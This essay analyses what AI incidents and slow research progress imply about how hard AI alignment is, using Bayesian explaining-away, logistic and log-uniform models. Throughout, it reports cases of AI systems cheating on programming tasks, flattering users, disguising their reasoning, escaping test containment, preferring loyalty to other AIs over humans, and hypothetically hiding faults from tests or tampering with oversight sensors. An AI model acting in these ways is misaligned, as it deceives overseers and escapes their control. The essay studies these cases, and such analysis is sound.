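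In the table, learning that the developer was careless lowers the probability that the problem is hard if we already know the outcome, whichever it was, but changes nothing if we don't. This may look paradoxical, but it happens because careless developers have incidents more often. A careless developer has a 70% chance of an incident, which would put the probability of a hard problem at 64%, and a 30% chance of avoiding one, which would put it at 17%. These average out to the 50% we started with, so until we see the outcome, we can't conclude that the problem is easier just because its developers are careless.

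### Garriga-Alonso's argument

The AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, commenting on Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, credited Anthropic's work but also called alignment easier than expected. He thought Anthropic should keep going and everyone else should work on something else, but said "we’d be in terrible shape" if everybody quit.

His two claims are compatible, but the first weakens the second. If things are going well because Anthropic is careful, that is weaker evidence that alignment is easy than if a careless company had managed the same thing. In the simple model, a careful developer's success still lowers the probability of a hard problem from 50% to 30%, so he can credit Anthropic and also become more optimistic about alignment.

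Garriga-Alonso's best support for his optimism is in a longer post, *Alignment will happen by default; what's next?*, which describes crude methods that worked. In one experiment, Cundy and Gleave built a simple lie detector that reads a model's internal activity, then trained the model to avoid setting it off. The danger is that the model learns to fool the detector instead of becoming honest. Cundy and Gleave didn't update the detector during training to prevent this, yet the model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. Garriga-Alonso expressed surprise that it could be so easy.

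He also cites a test by Apollo, a group that studies deception by AI models. In the test, a model acting as a stock trader traded on inside information under pressure from its managers. The model almost never did this when its instructions strongly discouraged it, and almost always did when they strongly encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concluded that the model had been trying to guess what its managers wanted.

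Both results resemble success by a careless developer, because a simple method worked where we might have expected to need a sophisticated one. They are better evidence that alignment is easy than the good behaviour of a model that a careful company has spent years on. But the experiments were small, and a method that works on one kind of lie may not work on others.

Several people commenting on the post doubted that things were going so well. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long PDF and received invented ones that looked like what he wanted. When he insisted on real quotations, it invented more. Other commenters called this ordinary error, not lying. Another pointed out that Anthropic had found in its own tests that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when told to report the problem instead. These failures are much less serious than the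 incidents in the four-case table. But anyone who considers Anthropic careful can't easily blame carelessness for the cheating, or for the hacking incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

Hubinger agreed that current models are mostly well aligned, but he thought developers hadn't yet faced the hard parts of alignment. People can still check what these models do, and the misaligned ones have tended to state their bad intentions in their visible reasoning. If he is right, a careful developer would probably avoid a serious incident for now even if alignment is hard. Suppose that, if alignment is hard, a careful developer's chance of an incident is 10% instead of 60%. Avoiding one would then lower the probability that alignment is hard only from 50% to 49%.

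Garriga-Alonso answers that each generation of aligned AI can help people supervise the next, which will be only slightly more capable. Lermen, debating him in *Will we get alignment by default*, replies that current methods are too weak to scale and that we may get only one attempt. They disagree mainly about whether success with today's systems is evidence about later ones. The answer depends less on how careful Anthropic is than on how quickly the task changes as AI becomes more capable.

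### When carelessness points to a harder problem

Carelessness can explain away a failure only if it could have caused that failure on an easy problem. Suppose instead that carelessness matters only when the problem is hard. On an easy problem, any developer has a 5% chance of an incident. On a hard problem, the chance is 10% for a careful developer and 90% for a careless one. An incident then raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 91%. Learning that the developer was careless raises it further, to 95%, while learning that it was careful lowers it to 67%.

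Henrion and Druzdzel illustrate this reversal with a fire, which needs both flammable material and a source of ignition. If we see smoke and then find flammable material, we should become more confident that there was also a source of ignition, because the material alone wouldn't explain the smoke.

They also proved exactly when each pattern applies, for two causes that are independent beforehand. Applied to our case, their test compares two products:

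P(incident | hard, careless) × P(incident | easy, careful)

P(incident | hard, careful) × P(incident | easy, careless)

Learning that the developer was careless lowers the probability of a hard problem if the upper product is smaller than the lower one, raises it if the upper product is larger, and leaves it unchanged if the two are equal. In the original four-case table, the upper product is 4.5% and the lower one is 30%, so carelessness explains away part of the incident. With the new figures, the products are 4.5% and 0.5%, so learning of the carelessness raises the probability of a hard problem. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, named the property that determines which of these patterns occurs "product synergy".

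Another way to apply the test is to compare how much carelessness multiplies the chance of an incident on easy and hard problems. In the original table, it makes an incident 10 times as likely on an easy problem but only 1.5 times as likely on a hard one. In the new example, it makes no difference on an easy problem and makes an incident 9 times as likely on a hard one.

If carelessness multiplies the chance of an incident by the same factor on easy and hard problems, an incident is equally strong evidence of a hard problem whether or not the developer was careless. Suppose carelessness doubles the chance, from 5% to 10% on an easy problem and from 40% to 80% on a hard one. If the two kinds of problem were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a hard problem after an incident is 89%, whether the developer was careful, careless or we don't know which. It would therefore be a mistake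 to compare the percentage points that carelessness adds, which are 5 on the easy problem and 40 on the hard one.

The argument about success doesn't reverse with the new figures. A period without an incident lowers the probability of a hard problem to 34%, and learning that the developer was careless lowers it further, to 10%. If carelessness is disastrous on hard problems and harmless on easy ones, a careless developer who avoids trouble is even better evidence that the problem is easy.

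Real incidents can also have causes that nobody has identified. CBS News reported that after Grok praised Hitler, Musk called it "too compliant to user prompts", which puts some of the blame on users who baited it. In *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, Druzdzel and Henrion showed that the original condition is insufficient when there are other, unobserved causes.

Suppose that when users bait a chatbot, the chance of an incident is 50%, regardless of how hard the problem is or how careless the developer is. When users don't bait it, the chance is 90% if the problem is hard and the developer is careless, and zero otherwise. If we know whether users baited the chatbot, learning after an incident that the developer was careless doesn't change the probability that the problem is hard. But if we don't know, and baiting had a prior probability of 50%, learning this raises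 the probability of a hard problem from 66% to 74%. This is because carelessness makes it more likely that the incident happened without baiting, and in this example an incident without baiting requires a hard problem. We therefore have to average each chance over the baited and unbaited cases before applying the two-product test.

### Which failures fit which pattern

A careless developer's failure tends to be weaker evidence that alignment is hard if the carelessness caused the bad behaviour than if it only failed to stop it. Careless instructions or training can make even an easily aligned system misbehave, so they tend to explain the failure whether or not alignment is hard. A missing safeguard usually matters only if the system does something the safeguard should have stopped. Learning that the safeguard was missing may therefore leave the probability that alignment is hard unchanged,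 or raise it.

If xAI's account is true, Grok's "white genocide" replies are the clearest example of carelessness producing the behaviour. But 404 Media's *Why did Grok start talking about white genocide* drew nearly the opposite lesson, that such models are "a little harder to steer than people imagine". It quoted Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, who said it isn't easy to make a model spread one person's ideology quickly. Whoever changed the instructions may have wanted Grok to give a particular opinion only when someone asked about South Africa. If so, the change didn't work as intended, and a more careful person might have had the same trouble. Nobody outside xAI knows what the change was meant to achieve, but the review process failed either way.

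The July 2025 incident, in which Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", is more mixed evidence. According to 80,000 Hours' *If we can't control MechaHitler, how will we steer AGI?*, xAI resolved it within 16 hours, but only by reverting to an earlier version. The quick fix suggests that a recent change caused the behavior, but it doesn't show that xAI could have made Grok less "politically correct", as the company wanted, without the side effects.

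An expert quoted in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* said he would have used a separate model to detect and block hate speech. He said that relying only on a line in the instructions to restrain Grok would be like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. But a missing filter explains only how the replies reached the public, and he thought a change in training was more likely than the instructions to have caused them. If a training change unexpectedly produced praise for Hitler, that would be better evidence that alignment is hard than a badly worded instruction would be, though the change could also have been careless.

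Such failures also become less informative as people learn to expect them. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and users baited it into praising Hitler in less than a day. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recalled that case and quoted an expert who considers such behaviour a chronic problem of chatbots that rely on machine learning. If so, a careful developer might have the problem too. But by 2025 any developer could have known about Tay and prepared for something similar, so failing to prepare was more careless than in 2016.

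Fiora's *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* (2026) lists three kinds of failure in OpenAI's models and blames the company's habit of training for the behaviour it wants to see without attending to the model's motives. One is the extreme flattery of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Any developer who rewards a model for pleasing people risks getting a flatterer, even if alignment is easy, so OpenAI's choice of training mostly explains the flattery and leaves it as weak evidence of difficulty. But if every practical substitute for those ratings has similar flaws, the flattery is also evidence that alignment is hard.

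Fiora's second example, the strange and often unreadable reasoning of the model o3, is weaker because OpenAI may not have been careless. Fiora suspected that OpenAI had punished the model for openly reasoning about cheating and so taught it to disguise its thoughts. One commenter replied that OpenAI had understood that danger before it trained o3 and that there was too little evidence for the accusation.

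The Hugging Face attack, Fiora's third example, could fit either pattern. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and taken actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Many security practitioners blame weak containment, but that only made it possible for the models to get out. If alignment were easy, we would expect a model to stay within its test even when it could leave. Learning that the containment was weak should therefore do little to lower our estimate of the difficulty, and could raise it slightly. The incident would be weaker evidence of a hard problem if OpenAI had carelessly trained the models to win by any means, because that could explain why they tried to get out.

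*How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favoured carelessness in training as the explanation for why most of the agents had reportedly chosen loyalty to one another over humans. The post could not explain this without "gross negligence, malice or recklessness" by the people who designed the training, and asked whether its reasoning had missed anything. It omitted the possibility that careful people were working on a hard problem, which has a probability of 29% after an incident in the original four-case table. Dismissing that possibility would require a reason to think that careful developers rarely have such failures even when alignment is hard.

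Fiora had also expected Anthropic's Claude models to behave better, but later added a note to the post saying that this prediction had failed and that readers should trust the rest of it less. One commenter suspected that reinforcement learning currently outweighs differences in how companies train their models' character. If so, OpenAI's carelessness explains less than Fiora thought, because a developer that trained character more carefully would have had much the same problems.

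How far the faulty set-up explains the incidents in Irregular's tests depends on what the models believed. Faulty isolation let the models reach real systems, but they had also been instructed to hack, and a perfectly obedient model that mistook a real system for part of the exercise would have attacked it too. The set-up explains more of an incident the more reason the model had to believe that everything it could reach was a permitted target, and much less if the model recognised that it had left the test and carried on anyway.

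## The view that difficulty depends on who is attempting the problem

So far we have treated alignment as hard or easy regardless of who attempts it, but "hard" often means hard for someone. A beginner may be unable to finish a crossword that takes a regular solver ten minutes, and both are right about how hard it was. Some of the most pessimistic people in AI safety talk about alignment this way. They think people with a more mature science could make a superintelligence safe without much trouble, but that the people now attempting it will almost certainly fail.

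Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Nate Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out this view in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work reliably in practice. He doesn't claim that alignment is impossible. He compares the situation to an early mistake in neural network design. For decades, most researchers used a complicated mathematical function that passed training signals poorly through many layers, before the field found and adopted a much simpler function, which just turns negative numbers into zero and works far better.

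Today's researchers don't have the textbook, and they have to get alignment right on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. People can learn from earlier failures, but nobody would be left to learn from that one. He thinks that with unlimited retries, we would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

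Retries help a lot even if nobody learns from them. A team with a 12% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real engineers also learn from their failures, so being limited to one attempt reduces their chance of success by even more than this example suggests.

Yudkowsky's pessimism doesn't come from a demanding definition of success, either. He would accept a powerful AI that did some hugely important job if its chance of killing more than a billion people was below 50%, which is a far lower standard than any of Carlsmith's.

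### Space probes

The obvious reply is that developers can practise on weaker AI systems first. Yudkowsky answered it in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He points out that NASA also practised before launching its space probes and still lost some of them.

The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. Its designers had built it to receive new software by radio in case something went wrong after launch. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

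NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes and knew the relevant physics almost exactly, but tests on Earth couldn't fully reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

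Yudkowsky thinks AI developers are in a much worse position than NASA was, because a superintelligence would differ from today's models far more than a flight to Mars differs from a test in a vacuum chamber, and because developers understand the inside of their models far less well than NASA understood valves and fuel. He compares them to medieval alchemists, who had plenty of recipes that worked but couldn't predict which new ones would. He also doesn't think NASA's discipline would make up for the missing science. He says aerospace engineers would refuse if we asked them to use their methods to build a contagious virus that reverses ageing, because nobody knows what a working design would look like.

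These examples show that a first attempt can fail despite a lot of practice, but also that much depends on who makes the attempt. Yudkowsky himself says that aerospace engineers' probes succeed more often than not, even though nobody can bring one back for repairs. The Viking failure may also have been partly due to a lack of care, since engineers wrote the faulty update on Earth and might have caught the error by testing it on a replica. We also can't infer from either case how much practice on weaker AI carries over to stronger AI. Yudkowsky accepts that such practice teaches people something but doubts that it teaches them enough.

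### Failing before the hard part

In 2017 Soares listed technical problems that might force a leading AI team to stop and rebuild its system, and so lose much of its lead over less careful competitors. He later published the list as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. For example, the team might want an alarm that goes off when the system thinks about something forbidden, but be unable to identify the system's thoughts well enough to build one. Or it might discover that the system has the wrong goals and have no way to give it the right ones.

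When Soares published the list, he added a warning that "the real issue is earlier and more embarrassing". He expected that developers would have a huge pile of numbers and some makeshift tools that give them glimpses of what the system is thinking. They would see that it is trying to kill everyone and have no idea how to change that. Training it against the tools would probably just teach it to hide such thoughts. He worried that readers would instead imagine a team that finds its system mostly easy to align and runs into a few subtle faults.

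The problems on the list might be hard even for a team that understood its system fairly well. The embarrassing failure comes from lacking that understanding, so better science might prevent it. The failure would also be weak evidence of how hard the listed problems are, since the team would never attempt them.

An introductory note to the list describes the kind of developer that Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity needed. It would be highly safety-conscious, able to keep its discoveries secret, and have enough resources to reach human-level AI more than a year before anyone else. Its engineering would also be closer to NASA's than to normal machine learning practice. Most of these requirements are about the developer, but it would need such a long lead because of how much extra time Soares and Yudkowsky expected alignment to take.

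### A formula for relative difficulty

We can make relative difficulty precise with a simple formula. Let *c* stand for the competence of the people attempting a problem, here including their caution and resources, and let *d* stand for the problem's difficulty on the same scale. Then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*c* − *d*))

where e is about 2.718. If competence equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If we plot the chance against *c*, we get the S-shaped logistic curve that Karnofsky mentioned. How hard the problem is for a particular group is the gap between the two, *d* − *c*.

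An able team with a hard problem might have *c* = 0 and *d* = 2, while a weak team with an easier problem might have *c* = −2 and *d* = 0. In both cases, *c* − *d* is −2 and the chance of success is about 12%. If we watched one of these teams make a thousand attempts without getting any better, we could measure its chance of success very accurately, but we still wouldn't know which team it was. From one group's record on one problem, we can estimate only the difference between the group's competence and the problem's difficulty. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

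The same problem arises in scoring tests. The Rasch model uses this formula for the chance that someone answers a test question correctly, with *c* as the person's ability and *d* as the question's difficulty. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty would change none of the predictions, so testers choose the zero point by convention, often by setting the average difficulty to zero. They can still tell whether a correct answer reflects an able person or an easy question because many people answer the same questions, and comparing AI developers might help in a similar way.

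Yudkowsky used this kind of curve in a 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In it, a security expert called Coral hears about a company building drones to trade goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr. Topaz, hasn't seriously considered that people might trick the drones into giving away money. Coral thinks the countries will need drones from a project led by someone else, and that appointing a safety adviser under Topaz wouldn't be enough.

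She puts the odds against his building a secure system at a million to one. Tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, which would still be hopeless. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance of success to about 47%. In the formula, the advice adds 1.6 to *c* in both cases. Yudkowsky made up the odds as an illustration, and nobody has shown that success at alignment follows this curve.

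### Hubinger and Dickens on the steam engine

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger considers the case where alignment is near the easy end of Olah's scale, around "steam engine". Developers would only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. Hubinger thinks "we’re very much up to that challenge", and adds that failing in that case would be particularly embarrassing.

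Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, replied that we aren't capable of solving alignment unless governments and developers start taking the danger more seriously. The steam engine wasn't easy for the people who invented it. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but it had various problems and he eventually gave up on improving it. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes in 1769 and reportedly crashed it into a wall. Pumps don't need brakes, so earlier inventors hadn't needed to think about them. Dickens asks us to imagine that we have to build the first such vehicle and will die if we get it wrong.

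He describes two ways in which people could fail at an easy problem. A developer might align a fairly powerful AI and then use the same methods on a superintelligence, where they don't quite work. Small changes would fix the methods, but the superintelligence hides its faults from the tests and escapes before anyone can make them. Or a developer might know how to align its system but skip the work because it fears a competitor will finish first.

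The escape scenario doesn't really contradict Hubinger, who defined the easy case as one in which developers can easily detect the faults. Dickens imagines a fault that the tests miss. The ambiguity in Olah's scale appears again here, because Dickens's problem takes no more work than a steam engine did but can't be solved by trial and error.

The case of a developer who skips the work is a better objection. The faults in this case are easy to find and fix, and whether "we" are up to the challenge depends on whom Hubinger means by "we". Anthropic's alignment researchers may be up to it while the company that wins the race isn't, even if that company's researchers are just as good.

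Even so, Dickens and Hubinger may not disagree much about the easy case. Dickens gives about a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment if alignment is easy and the methods that work on weaker AI also work on superintelligence. A 90% chance of avoiding it is compatible with Hubinger's statement that he doesn't expect us to fail. Dickens considers 10% "ludicrously high" for a risk of extinction, but he is more worried about the other cases, which he thinks are more likely.

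### Christiano's objection to the rocket analogy

SpaceX's Starship rocket blew up on its first test flight in April 2023. Yudkowsky used the failure to illustrate his argument that alignment must succeed on the first critical try, which he said would be like landing Starship safely on its first flight. Many people replied that SpaceX didn't need to do that, because losing a test rocket costs money but needn't kill anyone.

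The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought the argument failed even if alignment was exactly as hard as launching such a rocket successfully on the first try. In his view, the difficulty depends on how much more it costs to succeed without a failed launch to learn from. Developers can manage if it costs 10% more. If it costs twice as much, that is a problem but nowhere near certain doom, and if it costs ten times as much, it is a hard political problem. He saw no sign that SpaceX had tried very hard to avoid a failure, so he thought the explosion suggested only that never failing would have cost at least 1% more, or maybe 10%.

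In the formula, SpaceX's *c* on a test flight whose failure it could accept may be well below the *c* it could reach if failure were fatal. The gap depends on how much competence extra money buys. In the same discussion, one critic said that cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 1% would take at least ten times the budget and time, and probably far more. Christiano thought ten times was the more reasonable guess. Under a similar rule, in which ten times the budget multiplies the odds of success by ten, a 12% chance of success would rise to 58%. A project like Mr. Topaz's would still face odds of 100,000 to one.

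Christiano suspected that the analogy hid a much stronger claim. If Yudkowsky thought that having only one attempt made a rocket 10% more expensive but made alignment 1,000% more expensive, then most of his pessimism came from a belief about alignment rather than anything SpaceX had done. Christiano considered that belief conceivable but would have bet against it. He also accused Yudkowsky's side of blurring the difference between being unable to experiment and being unable to retry after a catastrophe. Yudkowsky says clearly in *Irretrievability* that he means only the inability to retry, so their remaining disagreement is about how much people can learn from experiments.

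Christiano is right that a failed test flight is poor evidence of what SpaceX could do if it had to succeed. But his argument shows only what developers could achieve if they were willing to make sacrifices. He said they should expect to do so, either by using up part of their lead or by working under regulation that rules out the fastest and easiest approach. A company racing its competitors may refuse to give up any of its lead and may lobby against such regulation.

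### Many small steps instead of one leap

Another optimist doubts that anyone will have to make a single huge leap. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* is a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Like Garriga-Alonso, its author hopes that people can align an AI of roughly human level, which then aligns a slightly more capable successor, and so on. As the systems become harder to align (*d* rises), the AIs doing the aligning also become more capable (*c* rises).

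The first AI in the chain might only need to follow instructions reliably on research projects that take a human expert a year. It wouldn't have to be trustworthy enough to run the world. Developers could then use many copies of it to train an AI for two-year projects. The copies could check the new AI's work together, or grade it against answers that only they had seen.

A commenter objected that this assumes the problem is already solved at the first step, and pointed out that Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour. Software can often detect cheating in a programming task, for instance by checking whether the model altered the tests. It is much harder to check whether a proposed change to an AI would make it more trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that a merely human-level AI couldn't solve alignment, and that one capable of solving it would be too dangerous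 to trust.

The small risks at each step also compound. If the chain had twenty steps, each with an independent 98% chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be 67%. Developers might recover from a failure at an early step, which would improve those odds. Still, the argument from small steps is a better argument against near-certain disaster than for expecting success. The optimist doesn't claim much more than that, and concludes that the book's arguments are compatible with a risk of takeover anywhere between 10% and 90%.

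### How much of the dispute is about words

One person might say that alignment's difficulty is 2 and our competence is 0, and another that alignment is 2 units too hard for us, but both would give the same chance of success. Both would also expect developers to do much better with Yudkowsky's textbook. The first would say that the developers had become more competent, and the second that alignment had become easier for them. To this extent, people who treat difficulty as relative disagree only about wording with those who think developers' conduct affects the risk but not the difficulty. Keeping "difficulty" for *d* is clearer, though, because otherwise we would have to say that a company makes alignment harder when it fires its safety team.

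The wording can still mislead people. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in Lawfare, quotes Yudkowsky's April 2022 remark that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". The first half predicts an outcome that depends on both difficulty and competence, while the second half is about effort alone. Anyone who reads the prediction as a measure of *d*, and then becomes even more pessimistic because of the lack of effort, counts the same incompetence twice.

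But what we should do about the danger depends on *c* and *d* separately, so that choice isn't merely verbal. Suppose zero on the scale is the standard of today's best engineering organisations. The able team with a hard problem has already reached that standard, while the weak team with an easier problem is 2 units below it. We could improve a team's institutions until they matched the best, or pay for research whose results add 1 unit to the team's competence. The figures are again only illustrative.

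| Change | Chance of success for the able team with a hard problem (*c* = 0, *d* = 2) | Chance of success for the weak team with an easier problem (*c* = −2, *d* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 12% |
| Institutions as good as the best today | 12% | 50% |
| New research worth 1 unit | 27% | 27% |
| Both | 27% | 73% |

Copying the best institutions quadruples the weak team's chance of success but does nothing for a team that already has them. Both teams would have had the same record beforehand, so we can't tell from it whether to spend money on reform.

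Dickens thinks a sufficiently safety-conscious developer would reduce the danger that someone rushes ahead without doing easy alignment work, but he thinks none of the leading companies has credibly shown that it would do the right thing. If alignment is hard, he expects even a careful developer to fail.

Hubinger puts more weight on research. He proposes, among other things, designing training that works the first time even when nobody can reliably check the result. Researchers would test it beforehand on "model organisms", AI models they have deliberately made misaligned to study the fault and try to remove it. This research would raise *c* by adding to what developers know, and a company with excellent management would need it as much as a badly run one.

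MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) lists the industry's lack of seriousness among the reasons to expect a superintelligence to have the wrong goals. But MIRI doesn't think a well-funded crash programme would work either, because too few people can tell a solution that would work from one that would kill everyone. Whoever set up the programme would need that ability themselves to know whom to hire. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about the existing field in *AGI Ruin*, and said that a billion dollars would mostly buy noise. MIRI thinks alignment could easily take several generations of researchers, so it wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence and track the hardware to enforce the halt.

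This makes sense if *d* is far above *c*. If the gap is 10 units, the chance of success is about 0.005%, and improving the developers' institutions by 2 units raises it only to about 0.03%. No feasible reform would make an attempt worthwhile, so it is sensible to prevent attempts until the science is much better. If the gap is only 2 units, the same reform raises the chance from 12% to 50%, which may be better than a halt that could collapse, as Plan A's agreement could.

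The size of the gap depends partly on whether alignment researchers can tell when they are making progress. If MIRI is right that they mostly can't, extra money for research adds little to *c*. Hubinger's model organisms are an attempt to fix this. Researchers plant a fault in a model, so they can check whether a method has removed it. But they would still have to show that methods that remove planted faults from today's models also remove faults that arise on their own in much more capable ones.

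## What slow progress in alignment research says about the problem

Researchers have worked on alignment since the early 2000s, and nobody has a method that the rest of the field would trust with a superintelligence. Some people conclude that alignment must be hard, because able researchers have tried for years and failed. Others reply that this failure is weak evidence of difficulty, since few people have tried, mostly for a short time and often on the wrong questions.

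### How much work people have done

According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018, and about 600 did by 2025. Many arguments about the field's record date from 2022 or 2023 and use outdated figures between 100 and 300.

A sixfold increase in seven years means growth of about 29% a year. If the field had always grown at that rate, its members would have done about 2,700 years of full-time work by the end of 2025, more than half of it from 2023 to 2025. A reasonable round figure for the total in 2026 is therefore 3,000 researcher-years. Very few people worked on alignment for most of the more than two decades in which researchers are said to have been failing at it.

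Other counts give different totals. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported a 2026 estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. The firm found 373 people working full-time on safety among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The first three companies called the estimate too low but declined to give their own figures. The estimate also includes people who work outside alignment, on security or on keeping chatbots from harming users' mental health.

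Counts of specialist staff also miss many academics. AI safety papers rose from 0.3% of those accepted at three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, and most of the recent ones have no visible connection to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. Rough estimates that include academics and part-time work reach up to 27,000 researcher-years.

### The argument that too few people have tried

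In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that nobody was tackling alignment adequately but that the problem was solvable. He compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning as a whole, and noted that OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems had about seven members. He thought the lack of progress was almost no evidence that alignment is intractable, because effort of the same level and quality wouldn't have produced GPT-4 either. He wanted an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for covid vaccines, and thought the existing field was more like a few grants for basic vaccine research.

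The comparison with GPT-4 shows that a small group can fail at a problem a large one could solve, but not that a large group would solve alignment. The engineers who built GPT-4 could measure whether a bigger model predicted text better, so they knew what to do with more money. Aschenbrenner himself pointed out that the standard way to align models relies on human supervision, and that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI that does work they can't understand. Without a substitute for that supervision, it is less clear what thousands of extra researchers should do.

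Other optimists made a similar argument around the same time. They counted about 150 people working full-time on technical AI safety, up from about five a decade earlier. They argued that important scientific discoveries have usually taken thousands of people several decades, so we shouldn't expect a field this small to have solved alignment even if the problem is no harder than usual.

One critic replied that headcount is a poor measure, because twenty people often do better on a difficult problem than thousands, who tend to end up chasing whatever is easy to measure. If that is true, the field's small size is a weaker excuse for slow progress, and the failure of a few exceptional early researchers is stronger evidence that alignment is hard.

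### A model for problems of unknown difficulty

We can estimate roughly how much to infer from 3,000 years without a solution. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simple model for problems such as nuclear fusion, where we don't know even roughly how much work a solution will take. By contrast, we could estimate fairly well what it would cost to give every child a laptop.

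The model treats difficulty as a threshold *D*. People solve the problem completely once they have put in *D* units of effort, and not at all before then. Since we don't know the scale of *D*, we spread our belief evenly over its logarithm. This is a log-uniform prior, and it makes every tenfold range equally likely, so *D* is as likely to lie between 30 and 300 researcher-years as between 300,000 and 3 million. If *x* is the least effort that could plausibly be enough and *y* is the most that could be necessary, the chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is

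P(*D* ≤ *z*) = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to this chance, so the first thousand years of work are worth far more than the hundredth thousand.

If people have spent *z* without success, we rule out every value of *D* below *z* and scale up the rest so that the probabilities again add to one. The chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds is then

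ln 2 / ln(*y*/*z*)

Suppose alignment could take up to 3 million researcher-years, which is close to a rough estimate of all the work on rocketry that led to the Moon landings. With 3,000 researcher-years spent so far, *y*/*z* is 1,000, and the next doubling of total work has a 10% chance of solving alignment. At its recent growth rate, the field would complete that doubling in a little under three years.

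The lower limit *x* doesn't appear in the second formula, so two people with the same upper limit should now agree, even if one once thought that three researcher-years might be enough and the other never expected success in under 1,000. The first person has learned more from the failure. The upper limit has a moderate effect. Raising it tenfold, to 30 million, lowers the chance of success in the next doubling from 10% to 7.5%, and cutting it tenfold raises the chance to 15%.

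The model has the odd consequence that the longer people fail, the more likely the next doubling of work is to succeed, because they are getting closer to the limit at which we have assumed success is certain. Cotton-Barratt also discussed an alternative, the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. With that distribution, the next doubling's chance of success stays the same however much work people have done.

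Both versions assume that a solution exists. When a reader raised this, Cotton-Barratt agreed and suggested using the model only to estimate the chance of success if the problem is solvable. Suppose we initially gave a 10% chance that alignment is impossible, and otherwise thought it would take between 3 and 3 million years of work. After 3,000 years without a solution, the probability that it is impossible rises to 18%, and the chance that the next doubling of total work succeeds is about 8%, compared with 10% if we assume a solution exists.

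### Work on the wrong questions

This calculation treats all 3,000 years as useful work, but the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most of it was not. He compared the field to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park and searches for them under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his view, most researchers choose problems because they are easy, whether or not humanity's survival depends on solving them.

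Wentworth imagines two new graduates, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when people can't check its answers. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AIs argue against each other before a human judge. He produces some small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him, and over time the field fills up with people like him.

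Individual researchers also drift towards easier questions. Wentworth's third character, Carol, realises that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide the faults they need to correct. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. She later justifies this, for example by arguing that her work will help align near-term AIs, which can then solve the harder problem.

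AI companies may add to the effect. Wentworth describes a chief executive who hears from two experts, one who says that alignment is incompatible with a race and another whose views leave some room for racing. The executive adopts the second expert's views as company policy, so the research the company pays for starts from an optimistic view of the problem.

If only a tenth of past effort was well directed, the problem looks easier than slow progress suggests, because the field has done 300 useful years of work instead of 3,000. The chance that 3,000 well-directed years in total would be enough is then ln 10 / ln 10,000, or 25%. But reaching that total depends on people changing direction. If they do another 3,000 years of work and again put only a tenth of it into the right questions, they add just 300 useful years. Their chance of success is then 7.5%, lower than the 10% we get by assuming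 that nobody wasted any effort.

The table shows how much the record should change our view of the problem, starting from a range of 3 to 3 million researcher-years.

| Useful work so far, without a solution | Chance that alignment needs more than 300,000 years of work | Median estimate of the total work needed | Chance that doubling the useful work succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 3,000 years | – |
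| 300 years | 25% | 30,000 years | 7.5% |
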